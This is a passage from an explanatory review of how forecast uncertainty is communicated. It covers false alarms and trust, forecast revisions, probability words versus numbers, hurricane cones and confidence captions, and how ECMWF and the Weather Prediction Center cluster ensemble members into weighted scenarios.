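The experiment tested only a narrow range of false alarm rates, since even the most cautious setting reduced false alarms only from 68% to 53% of warnings. It gives little idea of what would happen if a service reduced them to 20%. A false alarm in the game also cost only play money, whereas an unnecessary evacuation can mean a hotel bill and several days without pay.

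Field studies of real warnings have produced conflicting results on the effect of false alarms. LeClerc cites Baker's 1991 analysis of hurricane evacuations, which found that most people who had left unnecessarily would leave again. He also cites Burnside's 2006 research, in which earlier false alarms often contributed to residents' decisions to stay. Dow and Cutter (1998) offer another explanation for staying, that residents prefer to judge the risk for themselves because official warnings do not account for their circumstances.

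The evidence for a false-alarm effect is stronger for tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents and found that those in counties with more false alarms reported taking less protective action, although their impressions of how often false alarms occurred didn't match the records. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), warnings for hazards with many false alarms gradually become less effective at prompting early action, but agencies can reduce the resulting scepticism by being open.

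These tornado studies measure what happened to people or what they reported doing, which matters more than a score in a game. But they compare different places, and an area with many false alarms may also differ in ways the statistics do not fully capture, such as having weaker houses or fewer shelters. The hurricane studies concern storms that people can follow on television for days, so residents can see why a storm missed them. LeClerc cites research on driver warning systems in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. When a tornado warning ends without a tornado, people often cannot tell why.

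### Why a 30% forecast survives a dry day

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on three of them. Forecasting "rain" every day would have been wrong seven times, and forecasting "dry" every day would have been wrong three times. No single day can prove a 30% forecast wrong, because the forecast allowed for both outcomes.

Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, suggest that a probability seems "less wrong" after a miss. They add that people already know forecasts are uncertain, so a forecaster who admits it may seem more honest. The salting game supports the claim that people already know this, since players who saw only a temperature and described their threshold for salting put it at 34°F on average, two degrees above freezing.

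Evidence is mixed on whether stating a probability protects trust when forecasts are wrong. In the first salting experiment, players who were given probabilities rated their trust higher throughout, but it did not fall significantly less than other players' trust when the forecast errors doubled. Their decisions, however, worsened less. In Burgeno and Joslyn's more recent experiment, stating the probability reduced the loss of trust after inaccurate forecasts.

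Stating the probability may also do little to restore trust after inaccurate forecasts. Among the 134 salting players who saw the less accurate forecasts first, those given probabilities made no better decisions than the others and trusted the forecasts no more. Even after the forecasts improved, this group rated them 2.36 out of 5, compared with 2.86 among players who had seen the more accurate ones first.

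A bad forecaster is harder to catch when the forecasts are probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain each day. If that is correct and the days are independent, there is still a 17% chance of five dry days in a row, so five dry days are weak evidence against the forecast. Ten dry days in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. People can lose a useful check on the forecaster unless someone keeps and publishes a record of forecasts and outcomes.

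### Forecasts that change or disagree

Forecasters often hesitate to revise a public forecast because they fear that a change will make them look unreliable. The Red River forecasters were similarly reluctant in 1997. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) describes a more recent case from Washington State. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters predicted extraordinary winds for that Saturday. The model soon showed a much lower chance of such winds, but the forecasters did not downgrade the public forecast. The storm weakened and moved further out to sea, and they were criticized locally and nationally.

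In three controlled experiments published in 2020, Burgeno and Joslyn tested the effects of revising a forecast by asking students to advise schools on whether to close for snow. Students saw one forecast two days before each possible storm and another the day before. The forecasts covered a small range of snow depths and usually changed by about two inches. Revising a forecast reduced trust, but an incorrect forecast reduced it more. When the final forecast was wrong, an earlier revision made little further difference to trust. The revisions also made students expect a wider range of outcomes and recommend closing more often.

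In the 2023 experiment, 398 students each made 130 decisions about closing schools, using real forecasts from historical records. They lost 2 points if they closed a school, and 6 points if they kept it open and at least six inches of snow fell. Half the students also saw the probability of six inches or more, and they made better decisions than the rest. This extended the salting results to a different hazard and decision. This time, revised forecasts increased trust, and the increase was larger when students saw the probability.

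Burgeno and Joslyn had expected the opposite. They suggest that revisions alerted students to the uncertainty and made their decisions more cautious. Another possible reason is that in the earlier experiments, half the forecasts were wrong whether or not they had changed, whereas real forecasts usually change because of new information. If students noticed that the later forecasts were more accurate, they had good reason to welcome the changes.

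The extra caution may have helped students partly because the game's instructions, taken literally, would have led them to close schools too rarely. The instructions told them to close a school if they expected six inches of snow, which many would take to mean that six inches was more likely than not. But with these costs, closing was the better choice at a probability of only one in three, so anything that encouraged caution was likely to improve the score. Where people already overreact to forecasts, more caution would make their decisions worse.

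Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021) showed people snow forecasts from two sources at the same time, one day before a storm. Disagreement between the forecasts did not significantly reduce trust, although inaccuracy did. People made estimates close to the average of the two forecasts and took protective action more often when the forecasts differed.

All these studies measured how much people trusted the forecast to help with a decision. They did not measure whether people thought the forecaster was honest or cared about their interests, and a public row over a revised forecast may damage that kind of trust more. The results still suggest that holding back a better forecast to appear consistent is usually a mistake, since the agency risks being wrong, and in the experiments wrong forecasts reduced trust more than revised ones did.

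Stating a probability brings these benefits only if the probability is informative. In one of the 2020 experiments, the predicted outcome happened half the time, whatever probability the students saw, and adding the probability had no effect compared with giving a single value.

### From the game to real decisions

Almost all this evidence comes from American students playing for a few dollars. The money motivates them to think, but they don't face the fear or inconvenience of leaving home. Students are also probably more comfortable with numbers than the general public, and more numerate people tend to make better decisions in the salting game. The average benefit may therefore be smaller for the general public, even though Mylne's review found strong support for giving the public probabilities.

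A player also makes 120 decisions in one sitting and sees the result of each, whereas a householder may face one serious flood in a lifetime. This practice can teach people what a 20% chance looks like, but it can also lead them to ignore it. People tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience, and often too much when they only read the odds. A householder might therefore be readier than a player to act on a first 20% flood warning, but the game cannot show whether this is true.

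In *A laboratory-based study of understanding of uncertainty in 5-day site-specific temperature forecasts*, students earned a small reward for picking the more likely of two outcomes, and those who saw a range around the expected temperature picked it more often. The task tested whether they could read a forecast but did not require them to weigh costs. More than 8,000 people played the Met Office Weather Game online, using forecasts in randomly assigned formats to help an ice-cream seller. Stephens and colleagues (2019) found that information about uncertainty greatly improved players' decisions and did not confuse them when it added nothing useful. But the players chose to take part, and their decisions did not carry the pressures of an evacuation.

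*Understanding the use of forecast uncertainty information in decision making (2009)* describes a nationwide US survey that asked about 1,500 people whether they would protect against a possible flood or frost. Such a survey reaches people outside universities, but it records what they say they would do rather than what they actually do.

Flood specialists have also played decision games. At a geoscience conference in 2012, Ramos and colleagues had participants choose how to respond to flood forecasts. In a game that Arnal, Ramos and colleagues (2016) ran at workshops in 2015, participants managed flood protection and could bid for forecasts. How much they would pay depended on how good they thought the forecasts were and how well they thought they had been deciding. Someone who has just had bad luck may therefore undervalue a good forecast. The workshop players were operational forecasters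 and academics who already knew what an ensemble was, so their choices are weak evidence of how a mayor or a fire chief would manage.

There is less evidence about professionals who receive forecasts. Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts*, cite a survey that asked German emergency managers at what probability they would start preparing for a storm. About 30% said 50%, and about 35% said 70%. Those thresholds would be too high if preparing cost much less than half of the damage it prevents. They may be reasonable for a control centre that has to call in off-duty staff. The survey did not measure the cost of preparing or the cost of the damage.

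Germany's weather service has given probabilities to emergency managers, road workers and electricity grid operators, including some who had said they preferred a single value. The team recorded which displays the emergency managers opened during their normal work, because people do not always do what they say they will. Those records can show whether managers look at a probability when they are busy, but not whether it leads them to call in the right number of crews.

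## Words, numbers and pictures for showing uncertainty

A forecaster who puts the chance of a flood at 30% can write "a flood is possible", "30%" or "3 in 10", or draw the odds on a map. Mylne argued for giving the public probabilities, relying on a review by Ripberger, Bell and colleagues that compares these formats. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (2020) describes how they carried out the review. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, followed in 2022.

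### How strong the evidence is

The team searched three databases in 2019 and again in 2020 for quantitative studies of weather and climate messages that contained probabilities. The searches produced 725 different papers, of which 29 met the team's criteria. Twelve earlier literature reviews led to another 37. The team then checked the works that these 66 studies cited and the works that cited them, and added 255 more. They give the total as 327, although these figures add up to 321.

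The team found about four in five of the studies by following citations, partly because it wanted to include research on health and insurance. As a result, some of the advice for weather forecasters is based on research into how patients interpret medical risks.

Two researchers scored each study from 1 to 3 on whether its results would apply to the wider public, whether its design could show cause and effect, and how close its subject was to weather hazards. Studies of whether people can use probabilities scored highest, while those of probability words generally scored low. Experiments with numbers were better at showing cause and effect, but their participants rarely represented the US population.

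| Recommendation | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Give a probability instead of a single outcome | Strong. Nearly all the studies agree, and most are about weather |
| Print a number next to a probability word | Strong, according to the team, although studies of words score low on average |
| Say exactly what event the probability refers to | Fairly good, but the size of the problem depends on how researchers test it |
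| Use percentages instead of frequencies | Mixed. Neither has a consistent advantage |
| Use dots or rows of figures to teach people about odds | Many studies, mostly from medicine |
| Allow for readers' differing backgrounds | Weak. The team found fewer studies on this than on any other main topic |

Ripberger and colleagues also recommend writing "1 in 5" instead of "20 in 100", but this advice is more doubtful. They describe an experiment by Pighin and colleagues (2015) in which pregnant women thought a risk was higher when they saw it as "1 in" some number, but understood it no better. The shorter form may attract attention, but a forecaster who wants to inform people without alarming them has little reason to prefer it.

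Other reviews have found similar weaknesses in the research. Only seven of the 89 studies in *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings* (Kause et al., 2021) used nationally representative samples. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, 2025) found that most of the risk communication reviews it covered were about health, and that North American and European research dominated.

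### Why "likely" is not enough

Readers may attach very different numbers to the word "likely". *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of one reader who takes it to mean a chance of at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%.

The meaning of a probability word also changes with the subject. Ripberger and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1 to 5% but may take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10 to 15%. People often use "improbable" for a chance of about 1%, while an expert may mean 10 or 20%. A "moderate" risk also worries people more if it was "low" the day before than if it was "high". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, cite research in which weather forecasters were just as inconsistent as other people when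 the context changed, even though they are trained to link particular words to particular numbers.

Several organisations have published scales that fix the meaning of each probability word, but the scales differ. In the table below, the US intelligence scale comes from Mandel and Irwin (2021), *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, and the rest come from *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

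| Organisation | "Likely" | Next stronger term |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | 55–80% | Very likely, 80–95% |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | 66–90% | Very likely, 90–95% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 66–100% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| NATO | 60–90% | Highly likely, over 90% |

An 85% chance is "very likely" in a US intelligence report but only "likely" on the other three scales. Few readers will know which scale applies or look it up. When David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports with a link to the scale, people opened it only one time in eight. Wintle and colleagues report that people given the link interpreted the words in line with the scale 27% of the time on average, compared with 40% for people who saw the numbers in brackets after the word.

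Budescu, Por and colleagues later tested 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. According to Fordham University, most participants took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as over 90%, to mean about 70%. Printing the numbers alongside the words doubled the share of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms. People also overestimate low probabilities expressed in words, according to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, so words tend to make forecasts sound closer to even odds than they are.

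Even with the figures in front of them, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, who reported the study for SciDev.Net, that some participants may have let their own views of the climate affect their answers. The IPCC's scale may also be part of the reason. Its "likely" runs from 66% to 100%, which includes all of "very likely", but a reader could sensibly assume that it stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

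Wintle and colleagues tested the US intelligence scale, whose ranges do not overlap in this way. Their 924 volunteers, about half of them Australian, read eight sentences from intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer meant in each. One group saw only the probability word, a second could open a table, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets.

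The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the total span of the two. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges overlap by 10 points out of a total span of 19, a score of 53%. Mandel and Irwin objected that this penalises readers for being precise. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% scores only 60%, even though that range is entirely within the official 55–80%. They rescored the data using the share of the reader's range that falls within the official one, which gives this reader 100%.

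The average score for the word alone was 32% on the original measure and 51% on the revised one. With the range in brackets, it was 66% and 82%. The table and the hovering box each scored only 60% on the revised measure. Words alone seem less effective on the original measure than on the revised one, but adding the range in brackets raised the average score by more than 30 points on both.

However, a reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" can just copy the range. The experiment mainly shows that people use a number in the sentence and often miss one they have to look for. This is useful to report designers, but the volunteers had no decision to make, so the experiment does not show that ranges in brackets help people make decisions.

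Writers often prefer words because an exact figure can imply more rigour than the evidence supports. A range also avoids this, and readers can see how wide it is. Kause and colleagues found that people understand a range better when it has both a lower and an upper limit, so "66–100%" is probably better than "over 66%". Budescu (2016) proposed that IPCC authors print the range beside the probability word and narrow it when their data allow, for example to "likely (65%–75%)". Where understanding is especially important, Ripberger and colleagues recommend putting the number first or leaving out the word.

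An organisation could also change its scale to match ordinary usage. Wintle and colleagues asked 809 people what each word meant to them without any context, then set the boundary between neighbouring words, such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", at the number people were equally likely to attach to either. Such a scale should surprise fewer readers, but it would be an average across people who disagree, so forecasts would still need to include the numbers.

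### What a "30% chance of rain" refers to

A numerical probability can also mislead readers who don't know its reference class, the class of cases it refers to. "A 30% chance of rain tomorrow" could mean that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, but some people take it to mean rain over 30% of the region or for 30% of the day.

In several of the studies that Ripberger and colleagues reviewed, a large share of the public could not pick the correct meaning of a probability of rain. Juanchich and Sirota (2018) argued that the "correct" answer was awkwardly worded. When they offered "30% of simulations predict rain in the forecast area" instead, the vast majority of participants chose it. Murphy and colleagues had suggested in 1980 that people understand "30%" well enough but are unsure what event it describes.

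Experts are not always clear about which event a rain probability describes either. Ripberger and colleagues give the usual correct answer as rain "somewhere in the forecast area" on the stated percentage of days, but the US National Weather Service defines the probability for any one point in the area. These two probabilities can differ greatly. If ten towns each have a 30% chance of rain, the chance that at least one gets rain is 30% when rain always falls on all of them or none, but 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰) when showers hit each town independently.

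The period a probability covers also matters. A 30% chance of an event in the morning and a 30% chance in the afternoon could mean anything from 30% to 60% for the whole day, depending on how the two are related. People also tend to assume that an event is more likely towards the end of the forecast period, so if they are given the chance of an eruption this week, they tend to think it more likely on Friday than on Monday.

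A clearer forecast would give the event, the place and the period, and then the class of days:

> There is a 30% chance that at least 1 mm of rain will fall at the showground between noon and 6 pm on Saturday. About three of every ten afternoons with a forecast like this have that much rain.

It is easy to be inconsistent about which event a probability describes. In their model wording, Ripberger and colleagues give a 2% chance of tornadoes "in the Oklahoma City metro area" and then explain it as a tornado within 25 miles of the reader on 1 in 50 days. These areas differ, so the chance of a tornado in each may differ too. Bell, Ripberger and colleagues (2020) note in *Where Are We and What's Next* that National Weather Service products also use different reference classes, so someone comparing two of them may be comparing different events.

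### Pictures and the mistakes they cause

The cone on a US hurricane map shows where the centre of the storm is likely to go. For each forecast time, forecasters draw a circle around the expected position, large enough to have contained about two-thirds of their errors over the previous five years. The cone joins these circles and widens because errors grow the further ahead the forecast looks. Viewers who don't know this can mistake the widening for a growing storm. They can also take the edge of the cone as the limit of the danger, although the centre leaves the cone about one time in three and damaging winds reach well beyond the centre. Because the circles are based on past errors, they are the same size for a predictable storm as for an erratic one.

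Instead of a cone, forecasters could draw the storm track from each ensemble member. Padilla and colleagues compared the two displays in 2017 and found that people could mistake the cone for information about the storm's size. Individual tracks gave people a better idea of where the storm was likely to go, but people gave too much weight to a single track when it crossed the place they were judging. If a map shows 20 tracks, a town under one of them may look much more at risk than a town in the gap beside it, even though the risk to both is almost the same. Across the studies Ripberger and colleagues reviewed, track lines made people more concerned but had little effect on how they interpreted the probabilities.

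People can misread a temperature chart much as they misread the cone. If a bar from 54 to 66°F shows the probable range of Saturday's high, a reader may take 66 as the day's high and 54 as the night's low. Joslyn and Savelli (2021) call this a deterministic construal error, which means reading a display of uncertainty as a definite forecast. They point out that few experiments can detect the error, because researchers usually tell participants beforehand that the display shows uncertainty. The error could therefore be more common among people who glance at a forecast on their phones than in the laboratory. A sentence such as "Saturday's high will probably be between 54 and 66°F" is harder to misread in this way.

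The width of a band can also change what people do, so whoever chooses it may in effect be setting the probability at which viewers act. Suppose a grid operator cuts the power whenever the band on a wind chart touches the danger line. A quarter of the possible outcomes lie above a 50% band, so the operator acts at a 25% chance of dangerous wind. With a 95% band, the same habit means acting at a 2.5% chance. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people acted more cautiously when they saw the 95% band.

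Forecasters can show probability as dots that people can count. If 20 dots are spread along a temperature scale, each stands for a 5% chance, so three dots below freezing mean a 15% chance of freezing temperatures. Doctors use a similar display, the icon array, to show how many patients in 100 would suffer a side effect. Ripberger and colleagues cite many studies in which icon arrays improved understanding, though they are rare in weather forecasting. Showing only the people affected, without the rest of the 100, tends to make a risk seem larger. Dots are also poor at showing rare disasters. A 2% chance is less than half a dot out of 20, so the designer has to leave it out or exaggerate it.

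Ripberger and colleagues conclude that no type of picture is best in general. They advise against bar charts, which increased misunderstanding in several studies, and suggest written labels to help less numerate viewers. Most of the studies tested a particular display for a particular risk and audience, so their error rates can't be used to rank the displays. Displays that combine several forecasts with different weights have further problems.

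### Confidence in a probability

A probability measures how likely an event is, while confidence describes how good the evidence for that probability is. Suppose a forecaster gives two rivers a 30% chance of flooding. The first has forty years of records and a well-tested model, while the second has a new gauge and a model that leaves out ice. The forecaster should have less confidence in the 30% for the second river, but that does not make a flood there any less likely.

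A council that has a threshold of 20%, must decide tonight and wants the lowest average cost should put up its barriers on both rivers. Low confidence matters if the council can find out more, for instance by sending an engineer to inspect the ice. As with waiting for tomorrow's forecast, the inspection is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision.

In August 2026, Fygenson and colleagues reported three experiments on how people respond to a confidence statement beside a forecast. About 920 Americans, recruited online, played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area at risk of wildfire. Each saw a series of charts with a 50% band for the next hour's wind and decided whether to cut the power before the wind passed 50 mph. A correct choice earned 5 cents, cutting the power cost 2 cents, and leaving it on in dangerous wind cost 10 cents. Cutting the power was therefore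 the better choice when the chance of dangerous wind was above 35%.

In the first experiment, with 296 people, some charts had a caption giving the forecasters' confidence as low or high, and others had none. The low-confidence caption made people more likely to cut the power when the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, and less likely to do so when it was 50% or 75%. The high-confidence caption made little difference, except for a small increase in shutdowns at 95%.

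The other two experiments added a medium confidence level and tested icons beside the chart or changes to the band, with similar results overall. Traffic-light colours worked about as well as text, but people associated them with danger as well as uncertainty. Medium confidence did not consistently differ in effect from high confidence, so a middle level may add clutter for little benefit.

Fygenson and colleagues recommend a low-confidence caption to "temper" readers' decisions, but in this game that meant moving decisions away from the choice that paid best. Cutting the power at a 25% chance cost players an average of 2 cents more than leaving it on, and leaving it on at 75% cost them 8 cents more than cutting it. The researchers had matched the outcomes to the percentages, so players had nothing to gain on average by also adjusting for the caption. The experiments show that people take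 notice of confidence statements, but they don't show that people use them well.

Real operators might have good reason to respond to a forecast's confidence level. If a low-confidence forecast turns out to be badly calibrated, the percentage alone is a poor guide, and an operator may be able to request another forecast before deciding. The players could not request one, and the researchers leave open how much a given level of confidence should change a shutdown decision. They also caution that the players were not experts. In an earlier study with a similar task, different displays affected grid operators and other people in similar ways, but the operators tolerated much less risk.

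### What forecasters can do

To help readers understand a forecast, forecasters have good reason to print a numerical range with both limits next to any probability word, and to name the event, place and period. These changes take little effort. Forecasters can also test a picture by asking a few people what it shows, without explaining it first. The answers would show whether people mistake a forecast cone for the storm itself, or an uncertainty band for the day's high and low temperatures.

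There is much less evidence about which format leads to better decisions. The road-salting games support giving a probability instead of a temperature alone, but percentages and frequencies did about equally well. Some formats change what people do without improving their understanding. Writing a probability as "1 in 5", showing only the victims or using a red warning colour can make a risk feel more serious, which helps if people are too complacent but does harm if they are overreacting. A forecaster who chooses one of these formats is partly giving advice and should have a view on what readers ought to do.

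A statement of confidence is more useful when it comes with a reason and, if possible, a time when the forecast will improve. Kause and colleagues found that people understood climate uncertainty better when given an explanation of it. A council told "We have low confidence in this 30% because the gauge is new, and an engineer will report on the ice by 6 pm" has a reason to wait for the report, if there will still be time to put up the barriers afterwards.

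## How an ensemble is reduced to a few weighted scenarios

Forecasters can turn an ensemble into weighted scenarios by clustering, which means grouping the members that predict similar weather. Each group becomes a scenario, and the group's share of the members becomes its probability.

Forecasters reduce an ensemble to a few weighted scenarios mainly to save time. The US National Weather Service's Weather Prediction Center prepares forecasts for three to seven days ahead from about 100 ensemble members. *The Use of Ensemble Clustering on a Multimodel Ensemble for Medium-Range Forecasting* (Lamberson, Bodner and colleagues, 2023) reports that forecasters often have no time to look at them all, so they settle for the average and the spread. *Better Utilization of Ensembles in Operations Through Clustering* (Colle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) adds that averages and probability maps don't help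 forecasters explain the different ways the weather could develop.

### What the average hides

Suppose a storm will either hit a coastal town on Saturday or pass out to sea. Ten ensemble members give these rainfall totals for the town, in millimetres:

> 0, 2, 4, 5, 7, 12, 40, 44, 46, 90

The ensemble average is 25 mm, but no member predicts between 12 and 40 mm. The storm misses in six members and hits in four. A town that prepares for 25 mm will do too much if the storm misses and too little if it hits. The standard deviation, about 28 mm, doesn't reveal the two groups either, because members scattered across the whole range could give the same figure.

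In *The Use of Weather Scenarios from Convective-Allowing Ensembles to Convey Forecast Uncertainty*, Yorgun, Wandishin and colleagues (2017) note that air traffic planners who use an ensemble forecast of thunderstorms often see only its average. They propose giving planners the most likely and second most likely outcomes, so that planners can prepare a "plan B".

### Grouping ten members by hand

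A common method is k-means clustering, where k is the number of groups. To make two groups, the forecaster picks two members at random as starting points, say those with 5 and 12 mm, and puts every other member with the nearer one. The members with 0, 2, 4 and 7 mm join the 5, and those with 40, 44, 46 and 90 mm join the 12. The group averages are now 3.6 and 46.4 mm. The member with 12 mm is closer to 3.6 than to 46.4, so it moves to the drier group. The averages become 5 and 55 mm, and the grouping is finished because no other member needs to move.

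The forecaster then uses the member nearest each group's average as that group's scenario. This gives 5 mm of rain with a weight of 60% and 46 mm with a weight of 40%. A single member has the advantage over the average that its rain, wind and pressure are consistent with each other. An average of several storms in slightly different places is usually broader and weaker than any of them.

With three groups, the 90 mm member would be on its own, and the scenarios would be 5 mm (60%), 44 mm (30%) and 90 mm (10%). The table shows what a reader would conclude from the scenarios alone.

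| Chance of | All ten members | Two scenarios | Three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 mm | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| More than 45 mm | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| More than 80 mm | 10% | 0% | 10% |

If the town's drains overflow at 45 mm, reducing the ensemble to two scenarios doubles the apparent risk of overflow, and reducing it to three halves the risk. The two-scenario version also omits the 90 mm member, which would matter to the warehouse with the 5% action threshold. If the warehouse floods when more than 80 mm falls, the ensemble gives it a 10% chance of flooding, enough to justify moving its stock, but neither of the two scenarios includes a flood. Printing each group's range (0 to 12 mm and 40 to 90 mm) would at least show that such a storm is possible.

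### The European Centre's method

Real ensemble members are sequences of weather maps, so forecasters must simplify them before grouping them. ECMWF has published groups since 1992. It introduced its current method in November 2010, after its ensemble had improved and the old method seldom found more than one group. *New clustering products* (Ferranti and Corti, 2011) describes the steps.

1. ECMWF chooses a region and a period. The region covers Europe and the nearby Atlantic, and the periods are days 3–4, 5–7, 8–10 and 11–15. Members must develop similarly throughout a period to belong to the same group. The comparison uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, roughly 5 to 6 km up, because the pattern at that level largely determines where storms go.
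2. It reduces the maps to a few main patterns. The ensemble has 51 members, including one unaltered run, but each map has far more points than that. ECMWF calculates the main ways in which the members differ, such as a deeper or shallower low near the Azores, and keeps enough of these patterns to account for at least 80% of the variation. Each member then becomes a short list of numbers that record how strongly it shows each pattern.
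3. It applies k-means to these numbers, trying two to six groups and many random starting points. For each number of groups, it keeps the split with the largest differences between groups relative to the differences within them.
4. It checks whether the groups are distinct by splitting many artificial ensembles that have no real groups. If no split of the real ensemble is cleaner than at least 55% of the artificial ones, ECMWF reports no groups. Otherwise it generally chooses the split that does best on this test.
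5. It takes the member nearest each group's centre as the scenario, and the group's share of the 51 members indicates its probability.

On 2 February 2011, the forecast for days 5 to 7 had groups of 22, 15 and 14 members, which gives weights of about 43%, 29% and 27%. All three scenarios began with strong westerly winds. By day 7, the westerlies were still blowing in the largest group, but had weakened in the second and given way to high pressure over the UK in the third. A reader who saw only the most likely scenario would have expected little change, although 29 of the 51 members were in groups that predicted a change.

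The test for distinct groups is lenient, because an ensemble with no real groups has a 45% chance of reaching the 55% mark for any given number of groups. ECMWF also limits how finely it divides the members, but a set of scenarios is still weak evidence that the weather will take one of a few separate courses. The number of groups does not measure uncertainty either, because members can be widely scattered without forming groups.

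Ferranti and Corti also measured how much information the scenarios lose. They replaced every member with its group's scenario and scored the resulting probabilities against the weather from January to November 2010. The scenarios scored better than the same number of members chosen at random, but worse than the full ensemble. ECMWF's *Clustering*, part of its guide for forecasters, describes the method as a compromise between condensing the output and losing information that may be important.

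### Four groups from three ensembles

The Weather Prediction Center combines 50 members from ECMWF, 30 from the US ensemble and 20 from the Canadian one. It keeps only the two main patterns and always makes four groups for each day. Lamberson and colleagues call the tool a variation of fuzzy clustering, in which a member can belong partly to several groups, but they remove any extreme outliers and then use ordinary k-means to put each member in one group. Forecasters see the average of each group rather than one of its members.

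The team's main example is 15 February 2021, when a strong front crossed Tennessee. Morning temperatures ranged from −15°C in the west of the state to 5°C in the east, and parts of the region had snow and freezing rain. The table shows the forecasts made a week earlier. The score measures how closely each forecast's departures from normal matched the real ones across the eastern US at 500 hPa, the level ECMWF also uses. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a forecast unrelated to what happened.

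| Forecast | Members | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all members | 100 | 0.11 |
| Group 1 | 39 | −0.07 |
| Group 2 | 32 | −0.33 |
| Group 3 | 23 | 0.82 |
| Group 4 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Average of the US ensemble | 30 | 0.61 |

The third group was very good and the overall average was nearly useless, but nobody could have known a week ahead which group to believe. Forecasters who tried the tool asked most often how to identify the best group, and the team told them that this didn't matter because the tool shows the range of possible outcomes. Forecasters usually compared the averages of the three ensembles, and anyone who did so here would also have seen one fairly good forecast, from the US ensemble.

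Lamberson and colleagues then checked six months of forecasts. At every range from three to seven days, the best of the four groups beat both the best of the three ensemble averages and the best of two single runs. For rainfall, the advantage was small and not always statistically significant. The evidence is weakened because they identified the best group afterwards, and the best of four attempts will tend to beat the best of three. The team acknowledges that adding groups raises the chance that one of them does best. Still, the check shows that the groups cover the possible outcomes better than the three averages do.

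Users also complained that the scenarios had no continuity from one day to the next, because the tool groups each day separately. ECMWF avoids this within each of its periods by keeping the same groups throughout. However, in *Comparison of Clustering Approaches in a Multimodel Ensemble for U.S. East Coast*, Kiel and Colle (2024) found that reusing groups from a forecast several days earlier or later made the scenarios less accurate than grouping each day afresh.

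### Whether a group's size is a good probability

Using a group's share of the members as its probability assumes that all members are equally likely to be right. If the ensemble is badly calibrated, the weights will be too. A model that predicts storm tracks too far out to sea will put too few members in the group where the storm hits, and no method of grouping can correct that bias.

Combining several ensembles also makes the weights depend on how many members each one has. ECMWF runs the most and supplies half of the Weather Prediction Center's members, so it has half the influence on the weights. If the Canadian service doubled its ensemble, the weights could change even though the expected weather had not. Giving ECMWF more influence may be reasonable, since Kiel and Colle cite earlier work in which its members were more likely than the others to be in the group nearest to what happened.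 But the weights should then depend on past accuracy, which member counts reflect only by chance.

Forecasters can test the weights in the same way as other probabilities. If a group contains 12 of 18 members, its scenario should be the closest to what happens about two-thirds of the time. *Assessing the Value of Clustering Convection-Permitting Ensemble Forecasts* (Gainford, Frame and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for two 18-member Met Office ensembles in the summer of 2023. One was global, with grid points about 20 km apart, and the other covered the UK at 2.2 km, fine enough to represent individual storms. The researchers grouped members by where the heaviest rain fell, ignoring the amount, and compared the scenarios with radar. The weights were reasonably reliable for both ensembles, especially at longer lead times.

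Kiel and Colle found less reliable weights in forecasts of more than 100 winter storms on the US East Coast. They divided 90 members into five groups, using 18 combinations of methods. One to three days ahead, several methods gave the smallest group too much weight. Seven to nine days ahead, all 18 gave too much weight to the largest group of rainfall forecasts. An overconfident ensemble would produce this second error, because the real weather would fall outside the main body of members more often than the forecast implied. The two studies are partly compatible, since the Met Office's UK ensemble runs only five days ahead. A forecaster can put some trust in member counts up to five days ahead, but should check them against past cases before using them for the following week.

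Gainford and colleagues also tested whether the finer detail of the UK ensemble produced better scenarios. Over the whole country, it gave no clear benefit, probably because the groups mostly reflected large weather systems that the UK and global ensembles share. It seemed to help when the researchers grouped forecasts for only Wales and central England on 12 June 2023, when thunderstorms caused flooding there. The global ensemble's scenarios were of little use. In the UK ensemble, 13 of the 18 members fell into one group, whose scenario was the closest to the radar over the 12 hours, and the other five had the rain further north or south. This was a single case, though, and the UK runs had started between five and ten hours later than the global ones, so newer observations may explain part of the improvement.

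In the UK test, the member closest to the centre of the whole ensemble was also usually slightly more accurate than the largest group's scenario, which is a reason not to treat that scenario as the best single forecast. In the earliest forecasts, almost 60% of the three-way splits of the UK ensemble had a group with only one member. Such a group can represent a distinct outcome, but it can also appear because the forecaster asked for more groups than the ensemble contains.

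### Grouping by what the user cares about

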